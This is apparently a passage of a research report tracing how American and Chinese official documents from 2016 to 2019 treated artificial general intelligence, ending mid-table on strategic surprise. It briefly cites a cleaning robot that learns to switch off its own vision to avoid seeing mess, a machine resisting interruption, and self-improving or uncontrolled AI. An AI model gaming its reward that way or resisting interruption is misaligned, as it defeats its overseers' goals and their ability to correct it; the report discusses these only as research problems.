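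The model fits best on safety. Scharre feared that armed forces in a hurry would skimp on testing, as the Pentagon did with the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Short of time, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. A rush to field narrow AI could cause similar accidents, or even unintended escalation between armed forces. But the Pentagon could investigate the crash and keep developing the Osprey, whereas in the model the contest ends with the first AI, whether it succeeds or fails.

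## What did American official documents say about AGI?

The fullest official American discussion of AGI in these years takes up about a page of the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016. The report said that AGI was a long way off and should have little effect on policy, but it also asked the government to watch for signs that AGI was approaching.

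### At least decades away

The National Science and Technology Council wrote that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow AI from general AI. It accepted what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In their covering letter, John Holdren and Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or before late 2036.

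The council's own evidence was less clear than its "very unlikely" judgment. A footnote gave the range of expert opinion on when AGI would arrive as 2030, only fourteen years away, to centuries away. The council also cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which half of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Assuming a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a constant yearly chance from 2016, the probability would be about 44 percent by 2036, much higher than "very unlikely" suggests. However, some respondents came from a conference on AGI, so the sample was not neutral, and the council called such predictions highly uncertain.

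The history of failed predictions gave the council better support. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. A review of 95 forecasts made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put general AI within 20 years. This record should also reduce confidence in pessimistic forecasts. Holdren and Smith were looking 20 years ahead, and the council itself cited a study which found that technology forecasts beyond ten years were rarely better than a coin toss.

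Official opinion changed little over the next three years. In November 2019, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* told Congress that experts generally expected general AI to take "many decades".

The council also described how AGI might lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which a sufficiently intelligent machine designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until machines are far ahead of people. Some people feared that humanity would then lose control of its future or die out. The council thought it far from certain that such an explosion was possible, and considered it just as plausible that machines would continue to improve gradually after passing human ability.

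### The argument that policy should stay the same

The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", partly because it thought the right policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, it said, the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

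The logic is valid, because a government gains nothing by working out which case it is in if the best action is the same in both. But the best action may not be the same.

The case for safety research was largely the same whether or not AGI arrived. The council quoted examples from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that describes a cleaning robot rewarded when it sees no mess. The robot might learn to switch off its own vision. This fault would be a nuisance in a cleaning robot but could be disastrous in a much more capable machine, so research on it is worth funding either way.

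Comments that the White House collected that summer support the council on this point. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces several of them. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of superhuman AI.) Two groups that disagreed about the danger of superintelligence asked for similar research. The main American association of AI researchers wrote that most of its field was sceptical about superintelligence, but it still wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. Bostrom's institute at Oxford took superintelligence seriously and proposed four research topics, including how to stop a machine from resisting interruption.

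Other policies do depend on whether the fears are justified. The council wanted a steady increase in AI research, which is clearly good if the fears are unfounded but leaves less time to learn how to control the results if they are justified. A government should also spend far more on safety research if it sees a 30 percent chance of disaster than if it sees a 1 percent chance. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) urged the government to prepare for a loss of control over AI, or for China suddenly getting ahead. Such plans would be a waste of effort if AGI were impossible.

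The words "almost exactly" and "near-to-medium term" leave some room for these exceptions. The argument was reasonable in 2016, when the best systems could each do only one job and an emergency planner would have had little to plan for. It weakens as AGI gets closer, and the council named no event that should make the government reconsider. A similar idea still appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), an account of a forum at the US Capitol in September 2025. The participants looked for "no-regrets" policies, which are worth adopting however AI develops, but also discussed what warning signs might show a transition to more general systems.

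### Bundy, MIRI and Hibbard respond

Alan Bundy (2017), an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, wrote in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* that the council's report "wisely ignores" concerns about the singularity, the moment when machines overtake people. He called narrow systems "idiot savants" and saw no sign that the disappointing progress in AGI would improve in the foreseeable future. His main complaint on this subject was that the council did nothing to help the public understand the difference between narrow and general AI. He wrote that people naturally assume a machine that is world-class at Go could at least cope with driving a car, because every intelligent creature they have met has general abilities.

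MIRI called the White House report "very promising", even though the report's message was that concerns like MIRI's should not drive policy. MIRI was pleased that the White House had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. It was a small organisation whose concerns many AI researchers dismissed, so a page in a White House report was progress.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was the most critical. The council had noted that many people compared AI's promise with the effects of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he argued that a better comparison was the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and played it down to avoid alarming the public, but he offered no evidence.

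Hibbard's argument about inequality is more useful. He wrote that human brains all have roughly the same intelligence, whereas artificial ones could differ in intelligence as much as buildings and ships differ in size. If wealth comes to depend on intelligence, and intelligence on the size of brain a person can afford, the gap between the rich and everyone else will keep growing. Eventually, people without such machines would be unable to follow the most important policy discussions. He therefore wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and methods of all advanced AI systems, and wanted governments to look for hidden ones as they look for nuclear and biological weapons. The council recommended transparency only in narrower cases, such as state and local systems that receive federal money.

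His proposal conflicts with the claim that policy should be the same either way. A worldwide search for powerful AI systems makes sense if they could overturn society, but would be absurd for software that recommends films.

### Three signs that AGI might be near

President Obama discussed AGI in an interview with *Wired* in the same month as the report. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away", but he attributed this impression to his science advisers, so his view is not independent evidence. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, though he also saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence on the horizon. According to MIRI, he said that if people could see it coming over three or five decades, their children or grandchildren could work out what to do.

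The council had asked researchers at its workshops what such benchmarks might be. They gave three kinds of answer:

- **Broader and less structured tasks.** Narrow systems would gradually widen until one of them could handle many loosely defined jobs. The example was a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning.
- **One method replacing many.** AI in 2016 used separate methods for different problems. A single method that could handle problems which had previously needed several would be a milestone.
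- **Transfer learning.** A system would apply what it learned from one task to others. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write Russian poetry, much more quickly.

These answers reflected a disagreement about how AGI would come about. Researchers who named transfer learning thought the way to get there was to solve particular technical problems, rather than to widen the range of tasks or merge methods. None of the answers included a threshold, such as how many tasks a system must perform or how quickly it must learn a new one, so two officials could disagree about whether the same machine had passed a milestone.

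### Did the government watch for them?

The council made three recommendations about monitoring. In Recommendation 10, it told its subcommittee on machine learning and AI to follow developments and report regularly to senior officials, "especially with regard to milestones". The subcommittee was also to update the list of milestones as knowledge advanced and to consider reporting to the public. Recommendation 11 was for the government to monitor AI in other countries, again with attention to milestones. Recommendation 12 was for companies to keep the government informed of their general progress, including whether they were likely to reach a milestone soon.

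There is little public evidence that the subcommittee watched for milestones, although this was part of its official role in 2016. By June 2019, the council's description of the subcommittee's duties no longer mentioned milestones. It listed carrying out tasks for a more senior committee, maintaining the national research plan and dealing with policy issues such as testing, standards and education. The *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, covered what federal agencies had done in AI research rather than how close anyone was to AGI. The subcommittee may have briefed officials privately, since the recommendation did not require it to publish anything. The change of president three months after the 2016 report probably made the monitoring harder.

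Other organisations did some monitoring. The intelligence agencies followed AI abroad, though their public assessment of January 2019 was about systems for specific applications. Researchers at Stanford University began publishing an annual AI Index in 2017, and federal officials cited it in their 2019 research plan. Companies had no general duty to report on their most powerful models until an executive order of October 2023. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in December that a defence bill would require a Pentagon committee to analyse technologies that could lead to AGI, which is close to what the council had wanted nine years earlier.

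The council also warned that monitoring could become harder because competition might make companies more secretive. In 2016 academics and commercial laboratories did most basic AI research and regularly published their findings. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, however, it withheld the model's size and the details of its training.

### What happened to the three signs

Transfer learning came first. In November 2016, a month after the report, Google researchers described a system that had learned to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. It could also translate between Japanese and Korean, although it had seen no examples of that pair. This was close to the council's example, but the system only transferred what it had learned from one translation task to another.

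GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, went much further. Its developers trained it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. A user could then show it a few examples of a new task, such as answering questions or doing simple sums, and it would often do the task correctly without further training. Within a few years, general chatbots could translate Chinese into French and write Russian poetry, the council's other two examples.

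One method has also largely replaced many separate ones. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design they had built for translation. By the early 2020s, other researchers were also using it for images and speech. In 2022 DeepMind trained a single transformer, Gato, to perform 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato was often mediocre, reaching at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of the tasks. Leading systems still combine several training methods and use outside tools such as search engines, but the separate programs for translation, speech and vision that the council described in 2016 now have much in common.

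AI has progressed faster on broad, loosely structured tasks done on a computer than on physical ones. By 2026 a single model could write large programs, prove new theorems and work for hours on a job that a user had described in a few sentences. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen before, but it often made mistakes and did only part of what a human cleaner does. Robots have lagged partly because developers have far more text to train on than recordings of robot movements. The council's only concrete example of this sign, a housecleaning robot, was therefore a poor guide to what general-purpose AI would do first.

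The signs were also less separate than the researchers had thought in 2016. Training one large network on varied text produced broader abilities, a common method and transfer between tasks all at once. An official checking the list in 2020 would have had good reason to tell the President that the gap between narrow and general AI was closing, only four years into Obama's three to five decades. Yet the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) still described AI's abilities to date as "narrow and deep" in its final report of March 2021.

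Officials could not have used the list to tell how long they had until AGI. GPT-3 could switch between tasks but made elementary mistakes, and none of the council's signs showed whether fixing those mistakes would take two years or thirty. The council's belief in a "broad chasm" now looks worse than its caution about dates, because much of the progress since the report has come from larger versions of the deep learning it described in the same chapter.

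### General AI as a research goal

The council told policymakers that AGI should have little influence on them, but it told the government's research agencies to work towards it. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the companion to the main report, listed "general-purpose artificial intelligence" among nine areas for long-term research. The goal was a system with the flexibility of human intelligence across learning, language, perception, reasoning, creativity and planning. It would be able to apply knowledge from one field to another and learn by interacting with people.

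The two documents are compatible. A goal that is decades away needs early funding, and the council pointed out that deep learning had taken more than thirty years to succeed. But the documents differ on how much experts agreed. In the research plan, the council wrote that there was "no general consensus" on timing, although most AI researchers believed that general AI was decades away. In the main report, published the same month, it described the view that general AI was decades away as the consensus of private-sector experts.

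The research plan also called for research on the dangers of self-improving machines. The council wrote that AI systems might eventually be able to make substantial changes to their own software. It asked for ways to check that such a system still followed its designers' goals, and to confine it during testing. It also wanted systems that could infer what their users valued, and values that a system could not remove by rewriting itself. The plan covered all this in one paragraph, but AI safety researchers still work on recognisably the same problems.

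The plan was less successful at predicting how general AI would develop. It divided the history of AI into waves. In the first, in the 1980s, engineers wrote experts' knowledge into rules by hand. In the second, from the 2000s, machines learned from large amounts of data. The council saw the beginnings of a "possible third wave", in which systems would build models that explain how the world works, making them both more general and easier to understand. Instead, broader abilities came mostly from scaling up the second wave's learning methods, and the resulting systems are still hard to interpret.

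The Trump administration kept the goal. It released its update of the 2016 plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, in June 2019, four months after an executive order that does not mention general AI. Officials had asked for comments on the 2016 plan, and none of the nearly 50 responses called for removing any of its seven strategies. Officials therefore reprinted the text of those strategies, including the passages on general-purpose AI and self-improving machines, with minor edits. They left out the chapter on the state of the field, which had described a third wave of AI.

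The 2019 update also added new material at the start of each strategy. Under long-term research, it reported that powerful new abilities had continued to emerge since 2016, mainly in well-defined tasks such as reading medical images. It called for "parallel sustained efforts" to achieve general-purpose AI, and listed common-sense reasoning, planning and continuous learning among the subjects that needed more work. This is good evidence that AGI remained an official aim of American research under Trump, but weak evidence of urgency, because the update set no target date for AGI and most of its wording dated from 2016.

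### JASON's advice to the Pentagon

The JASON study of January 2017 has AGI in its title, but the panel's main advice on the subject was that the Pentagon's AGI portfolio should be "modest", because the field was not advancing rapidly. JASON thought that using AI to augment human abilities was much more promising and deserved significant support. It saw an AI revolution under way but "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI" (quoted in ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*).

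According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, the panel cited Elon Musk's remark that AI is "our biggest existential threat". The panel replied that such warnings came from "dire predictions about one small area of research within AI", namely AGI, and did not match where the field was moving fastest.

This reasoning depends on treating AGI as a separate and small field. Few researchers in 2017 used the label, but some of those advancing deep learning were aiming for general intelligence. DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, described its mission as solving intelligence. JASON counted AlphaGo as a success for AI but not for AGI. The panel was right about the program but missed what its makers were trying to do. It did acknowledge that AI successes kept shifting the boundary between AI and AGI.

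JASON's more general advice has held up better. The panel told the Pentagon to invest in the most rapidly advancing areas of AI, including deep learning, and to employ knowledgeable staff to track them. An official who followed this advice would have been watching the field that soon produced general-purpose systems, even while accepting the panel's low opinion of AGI.

According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, JASON refused to count autonomous weapons as a step towards AGI because it thought the word "autonomy" confuses free will, which people have and AGI would have, with the ability to follow complex rules automatically. The Navy's X-47B, an experimental unmanned aircraft, could only follow rules. JASON warned that the Pentagon might add to the public's confusion by talking of "autonomous weapons".

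This argument is convincing for the weapons of 2017. Extra rules and better sensors would make such an aircraft more useful without giving it any aims of its own. The distinction is harder to apply to the AI agents of the mid-2020s, which do more than follow rules but don't have free will. A person still gives them a goal, but they choose many of the intermediate steps themselves.

JASON also warned that deep neural networks fail in ways that people find hard to anticipate, and that nobody yet had good methods for proving them reliable. It called this a potential roadblock to their use in lethal systems. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told Motherboard he agreed that existential threats were unlikely in the near term. He still wanted a treaty to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons, which he feared would spread to terrorists.

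A Pentagon spokesperson gave Motherboard a noncommittal response, saying that the department read and carefully considered all of JASON's recommendations. The department's later research was at least consistent with them. DARPA's AI Next campaign, announced in September 2018, included common-sense reasoning, which general AI would need, alongside more immediate aims such as security, reliability and lower power use.

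### A bill that defined AGI

Members of Congress tried to put AGI into law in December 2017. The *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, introduced in matching House and Senate versions on 12 December, would have required the Secretary of Commerce to set up a federal advisory committee on AI.

According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the bill defined AGI as a notional future system whose behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's "across the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". Most of the definition follows the 2016 White House report almost word for word, but the report required only the full range of cognitive tasks. A machine that could do all of a country's scientific research but could not comfort a child would meet the report's definition and fail the bill's stricter one, although a rival government would care much more about the research.

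The bill had six Democratic and two Republican cosponsors in the House, according to ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*. The last major action in the House came in May 2018. LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) lists the Senate version as dead after its referral to the commerce committee. In August 2018 Congress put a similar definition of AI into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, but the act did not define AGI.

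## What did Chinese official documents say about AGI?

China's State Council only hinted at machines beyond narrow AI in its 2017 plan. The hints are scattered through the passages on basic research, and some of them sound bolder in English translation than in Chinese. The White House report of October 2016 had defined AGI, estimated how far away it was and advised officials on how much to worry about it, but the Chinese plan did none of these things.

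### Human-level intelligence in the 2017 plan

The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) has at least two English translations. DigiChina published the better known one, and the Foundation for Law and International Affairs produced another, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The table compares their wording with the Chinese text.

| Chinese phrase | DigiChina | The foundation | Closer rendering |
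|---|---|---|---|
| 学习与思考接近或超过人类智能水平 | "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels" | "close to or more than human intelligence level" | Learning and thinking that approach or exceed the human level |
| 强泛化能力 | "strong generalization capabilities" | Left out | Strong ability to generalise |
| 类脑智能蓄势待发 | "human-like intelligence that awaits action" | "inspired by the brain intelligence are ready" | Brain-inspired intelligence is poised to take off |
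| 智能增长、常识推理能力 | "intelligence growth, and common sense reasoning capabilities" | "intelligent growth and reason" | Growing intelligence and common-sense reasoning |
| 通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | "common AI data models and theories" | "general artificial intelligence mathematical model and theory" | Ambiguous |

The State Council's promise to "approach or exceed" human intelligence, the boldest phrase in the plan, referred to hybrid-augmented intelligence, which combines people and machines. Human-level performance is a low bar for such a system because it already includes a person. A doctor who works with a diagnostic program, for example, should do better than the same doctor alone if the program is useful.

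However, in a 2017 paper, the Chinese computer scientist Zheng Nanning and colleagues used "hybrid-augmented intelligence" to mean both human-machine teams and machines with a built-in model of human cognition, which may work alone. Under the same heading, the State Council asked for research on intuitive reasoning and causal models in machines, which would be just as useful to a machine with no human partner. The term could therefore include human-level machines, but nobody committed to building them by using it.

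"Strong generalisation" is a more modest aim than general intelligence. In machine learning, a system generalises if it works on examples it did not see in training, so a face-recognition program that works well on new faces generalises strongly but is still narrow AI.

Two other passages come closer to describing general AI. In a paragraph on chips, the State Council asked for brain-inspired systems capable of common-sense reasoning, which people use to handle unfamiliar situations. In a paragraph on language, it asked for software that could understand and generate text in many styles, languages and subjects. The chatbots of the mid-2020s fit the second description well, but the State Council never presented language as a route to general AI.

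### One line in Box 1

The plan may name AGI once. Its Box 1 lists eight areas of basic theory, and the entry on big data ends with the last phrase in the table, which contains 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. DigiChina's translators wrote "common AI", which obscures the term, and also changed "mathematical models" to "data models". The foundation's translators wrote "general artificial intelligence".

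Chinese does not put spaces between words, so 通用 (general) could grammatically describe either 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) or the mathematical models. Under the first reading, the State Council wanted mathematical models of AGI. Under the second, it wanted general-purpose mathematics that would serve many kinds of AI.

The rest of the plan supports the second reading. The State Council used 通用 in at least five other places, always to mean "common" or "general-purpose". It applied the word to chips, software, a computing architecture, technical standards shared by the military and civilians, and, three entries further down Box 1, computing methods. However, the scientists who advised on the plan must have known that these six characters together would look like AGI to any specialist, and they could easily have changed the word order.

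Even if the line does mean AGI, it shows only that somebody involved in the drafting thought the theory of general AI was worth studying. It is the last of five topics in one of eight entries, and the State Council gave it no deadline, budget or responsible agency. The American research plan of 2016 went further by making general-purpose AI an explicit goal.

### "Robot alienation"

The plan comes closest to warning about advanced AI in a sentence on global governance. The State Council wanted China to do more research on "robot alienation" (机器人异化) and safety supervision, which it called major problems common to all countries.

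The document did not define "robot alienation". 异化 is the Chinese term for alienation in Marxist theory, where something people have made comes to have power over them. A robot that escaped its makers' control would fit that meaning closely, and officials trained in Marxism would have recognised the allusion. But the phrase could also cover milder worries, such as people becoming too dependent on robots. It is reasonable evidence that the drafters had heard the debate about losing control of AI, but they gave the subject only half a sentence, which reveals little about how seriously they took it.

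### Pan Yunhe and "AI 2.0"

The proposal behind the plan helps explain its lack of focus on AGI. Ding traces the AI megaproject to a proposal called "AI 2.0" from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government. The proposal's best-known advocate was Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former executive vice-president of the academy.

Pan (2016) based his argument in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* on AI's past failures. Japan spent $850 million between 1982 and 1992 on a computer meant to reason and process knowledge, but didn't achieve the breakthroughs it wanted. Starting in 1984, researchers on an American project called Cyc tried to enter all of human common sense into a computer by hand, but search engines and big data later overtook the project. Pan concluded that AI had failed whenever it did not suit the information available at the time, and that machines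 should gather knowledge from their surroundings automatically.

Pan argued that the internet, smartphones and sensors throughout cities had changed the goals of AI by 2016. Researchers had once wanted to use "a computer to simulate human intelligence", but he thought they should now build hybrids of people and machines, crowds that solve problems together online, and complex systems such as intelligent cities.

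One of his examples of a crowd was EyeWire, an American online game in which more than 165,000 volunteers in 145 countries coloured in images of retinal nerve tissue, helping scientists trace the connections between cells. DigiChina usually translates the Chinese term for this kind of collective intelligence, 群体智能, as "swarm intelligence", which may make English readers think of drones. The State Council also wanted research on unmanned systems that coordinate with one another, but it put that under a separate heading.

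Pan also had doubts about modelling machines on living things. He wrote that most robots modelled on animals had failed in use, and that the American military was going back to unmanned vehicles after trying a four-legged "mechanical mule". He recommended designing each machine for the job it had to do.

Pan wrote that machines could surpass people in specialised fields, but that general intelligence was "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years", or before about 2076. The White House's science officials had thought AGI very unlikely within 20 years, a third of that time. Pan gave no survey or calculation to support his figure, which is also the age of the field whose history he had just reviewed.

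His influence on the plan is easy to see. He defined AI 2.0 as "the new generation of AI", and the State Council called its document the New Generation AI Development Plan. He recommended five areas of research:

- turning big data into knowledge
- crowd intelligence on the internet
- "cross-media" intelligence, which combines text, images, sound and video
- human-machine hybrids
- autonomous systems, such as unmanned vehicles and automated factories.

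They are the first five entries in Box 1, and the State Council made them the theoretical core of the new megaproject. Pan had also complained that deep learning models were hard to explain and did not generalise well, and the State Council asked for AI that was easier to explain and generalised better. Pan later chaired the expert committee that advised the government on carrying out the plan.

China's main AI project therefore followed the ideas of Pan, who did not expect AGI for at least two generations. The State Council added three areas to his five: advanced machine learning, quantum computing for AI and brain-inspired intelligence. It grouped them as research that might change the paradigm of AI, so the drafters were willing to support approaches outside Pan's programme.

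### Brain-inspired intelligence and the China Brain Project

In research on brain-inspired intelligence, some engineers build chips whose units exchange brief pulses, as nerve cells do, instead of calculating continuously, which can save a lot of power. Other researchers study how the brain stores memories or learns from a few examples, and try to write software that works the same way. Better chips could also be useful for narrow AI. The link to AGI is the hope that copying the methods of the brain, the only known example of general intelligence, may produce another.

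The State Council wanted new theories of how a brain-like machine would encode information, remember, learn and reason, but treated this as a long-term aim. The plan's list of theories due to make important progress by 2020 names Pan's five areas but not brain-inspired intelligence, which comes first in the list of breakthroughs expected by 2030.

Most of the relevant neuroscience belonged to a separate programme, the China Brain Project. According to Ding, neuroscience was among the original megaprojects of July 2016. That year, the neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming and colleagues described the China Brain Project as "one body, two wings". The body was basic research on how the brain produces thought and behaviour, and the wings were the treatment of brain disease and brain-inspired computing.

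In its 2017 plan, the State Council wanted faster research in brain science, quantum computing and other fields to support major breakthroughs in AI. DigiChina's translation mistakenly has China using AI to support breakthroughs in those fields, which has obscured how the two programmes were meant to fit together.

The brain project started slowly. The science ministry did not issue its first large call for proposals until September 2021, when it offered about 3.1 billion yuan for 59 topics, many of them medical. The five-year wait suggests that the government was not in a hurry to reach AGI through neuroscience.

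### What the 2018 white papers said

Chinese institutes discussed general AI more openly than the State Council did. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which CSET describes as a think tank under the industry ministry, published the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* on 24 January 2018. More than 30 universities, institutes and companies helped write it, according to DigiChina.

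The writers distinguished weak AI, which performs particular functions, from strong AI. They used "strong AI", "general AI" and "human-like intelligence" for a machine that reached the human level, adapted to its surroundings and was aware of itself. This definition is stricter than the White House's because it requires self-awareness. A machine that could do every job in the economy without being self-aware would meet only the White House's definition.

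A paper from an official Chinese institute reported little progress towards strong AI. For the timing of strong AI, it relied on a forecast by the American National Science and Technology Council, which the White House had published 15 months earlier, that strong AI was at least decades away.

The writers also reported a widespread opinion that more data and faster computers would not be enough, since these were changes of quantity and not of quality. They said most brain scientists thought it would take centuries to understand how the brain produces intelligence, if anyone ever managed it. But the writers thought that within decades engineers might be able to map the brain's structure in detail, build a device that copied it and train the device, without first understanding how the brain worked. So far the opinion about data and computers has held up poorly, for the same reason as the White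 House's "broad chasm".

The white paper's chapter on safety warned that once an AI system is running, its decisions may have "unforeseen consequences for humanity". It added that AI, unlike nuclear technology, needs no expensive infrastructure, and that its spread is hard to track. It therefore said designers should make sure that a system's goals match the interests and morals of most people. AI safety researchers call this the alignment problem, and many worry about it mainly because of AGI. The white paper's detailed examples, however, were about ordinary systems, such as software that learns from a university's past admissions to discriminate against female applicants.

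The Chinese institute CAICT published its white paper on AI security that September. The paper mentions the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines that American and European researchers had drawn up in 2017, some of which concern superintelligence and self-improving machines. But AGI is not among the dangers the paper lists, which are risks to networks, data, algorithms, information, society and the state. The military risks it lists come from using AI in combat and to shape public opinion.

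Later in that white paper, CAICT said it wanted to "promote a move from specialized intelligence toward general intelligence", in DigiChina's translation. It suggested doing this by working with foreign researchers on transfer learning and brain-like learning. Its reason was that deep learning systems were hard to explain and broke down in unfamiliar conditions, and it expected more general systems to be more reliable.

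Tan Tieniu, the scientist who had spoken to senior legislators about the ZTE ban, wrote about general AI in early 2019 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory. He said that research on general AI still had a long way to go, but that the move from specialised to general systems was an inevitable trend. As evidence he cited the 2016 American research plan's emphasis on general AI, an emphasis that most American commentary ignored.

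In October 2019, a standards group went a little further in its *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper 2019 Edition*, available in English from CSET. The group worried that autonomous algorithms might improve themselves, and that unplanned behaviour could make them even harder to understand. The US National Science and Technology Council had written about self-improving machines three years earlier, and neither body treated them as a present problem.

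### The principles of 2019

Two Chinese organisations published ethical principles for AI within a month of each other, and both addressed more advanced future systems. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute supported by the science ministry and the city government, released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019. It released them jointly with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry group that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

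The last of the 15 Beijing principles calls for continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". Another calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The principles do not forecast when AGI will arrive or propose any limits on building it.

The national principles came out on 17 June. An expert committee wrote them. The science ministry had created the committee earlier that year, with Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua, as chair. The last of the eight principles, on "agile governance", calls for continued research on the potential risks of more advanced future AI, so that AI always develops in ways that benefit society. The document does not use the terms AGI or superintelligence.

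The overlap was probably not a coincidence, since Zeng Yi, a specialist in brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, ran the Beijing academy's centre for AI ethics and also sat on the national committee. (He is not the arms executive of the same name.) The national text had more official authority but vaguer wording. The vagueness may reflect caution, or the compromises of a committee that had to speak for a ministry.

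Neither set of principles is law, and neither obliged companies to do anything about advanced AI. But they show that concern about AGI was respectable among Chinese scientists and acceptable to their official sponsors well before Chinese leaders began to speak about general AI in 2023. Opinion was still divided. Ding describes a book from Tencent's research institute that discusses the Asilomar principles at length and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. He also found Chinese AI leaders who dismissed talk of regulation and philosophy, and no agreement on where AI would end up.

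### Was China already pursuing AGI?

William Hannas, a former CIA analyst at Georgetown University's CSET, gives a very different account of these years. In a 2020 study, he and his colleagues described a nationwide Chinese effort since 2016 to merge AI with neuroscience. They divided it into three lines of research: brain-inspired AI, mapping the connections between nerve cells, and devices that link brains to computers. In a 2022 study, they argued that China's strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030 included the pursuit of general AI, and identified 30 Chinese institutions working on at least one part of it.

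They have good evidence that the research existed and that the state paid for some of it. A national engineering laboratory for brain-inspired intelligence opened in Hefei in 2017, and Beijing and Shanghai each founded a brain research centre in 2018. The State Council's sentence about using brain science to support AI also helps their case when it is translated correctly.

Some Chinese scientists openly stated that AGI was their goal. In August 2019, a team at Tsinghua published a paper in *Nature* with "Towards artificial general intelligence" in its title. It introduced Tianjic, a chip that could run both conventional neural networks and networks of pulsing, brain-like units. The team used one chip to control a riderless bicycle, which kept its balance, followed a person, avoided obstacles and obeyed spoken commands. Although the bicycle combined several abilities, engineers had prepared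 it for each of them, so it was still far from general intelligence.

Ding and Zeng Jinghan take the opposing view, although neither was replying to Hannas. Ding calls economic benefit the "primary, immediate driving force" behind Chinese AI, and Zeng also puts growth first. The industry ministry's numerical targets support this view. So does Pan's 60-year estimate, because a government that was counting on AGI is unlikely to have given Pan such a large role.

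The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they rely on different evidence. Hannas and colleagues mostly looked at what scientists were studying and hoped to achieve, while Ding and Zeng looked at why officials supported AI and what they expected in return. A professor who hopes to build AGI can win a grant for brain-inspired computing from an official who wants cheaper chips.

Hannas is right that general AI was a research goal in Chinese laboratories with state support, years before it became a political slogan. The claim that it was a central aim of the state before 2020 is much weaker. Counting institutions that study the brain doesn't show how much money they received for AGI, or whether any official had asked them to work on it. By the same test, AGI would also have been a central aim of the United States. In 2016 the US intelligence agencies' research office was spending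 about $100 million on MICrONS, a programme that mapped part of a mouse's brain in order to improve machine learning.

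## Did either government expect strategic surprise from AGI?

No public document from before 2020 shows that the American or Chinese government expected the other to gain a sudden, decisive advantage from AGI. Agencies in both countries paid for AGI research, but a government can do that without expecting a rival to build AGI soon. Both governments did fear being surprised by narrow AI. The conclusion about AGI is firmer for the United States, because its officials considered the subject and decided it should have little effect on policy, while China's State Council barely mentioned it.

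### What an expectation of surprise looks like

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, shows how a government behaves when it thinks a rival may be close to a decisive technology. American leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first. They were wrong, but their fear left six kinds of evidence:

- **Forecasts.** In 1941 a British committee told its own government, and then Washington, that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943.
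- **Intelligence tasking.** The US Army sent a special unit, the Alsos Mission, to Europe to find out how far German scientists had got.
- **A dedicated budget.** The project cost about $2 billion.
- **Secrecy.** American physicists stopped publishing their research on nuclear fission.
- **Contingency plans.** Before the Normandy landings, the Army shipped radiation detectors to Britain in case German forces used radioactive material against the troops.
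- **Diplomacy.** In 1943 the United States and Britain agreed not to share information about the bomb with other countries without each other's consent.

A worried government might not do all six. Budgets and intelligence units are better evidence than forecasts, because they take money and people away from other work. The fear must also be about a rival. An official who thinks AGI might escape everyone's control fears a disaster, but not a strategic surprise.

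The table applies the six tests to AGI between 2016 and 2019. "Weak" means that the evidence is consistent with a government expecting strategic surprise from AGI, but another explanation is more likely.

| Evidence | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Strong evidence against: officials thought AGI very unlikely before late 2036 | Some evidence against: no official date, but Pan Yunhe, a leading adviser, thought it unlikely within 60 years |
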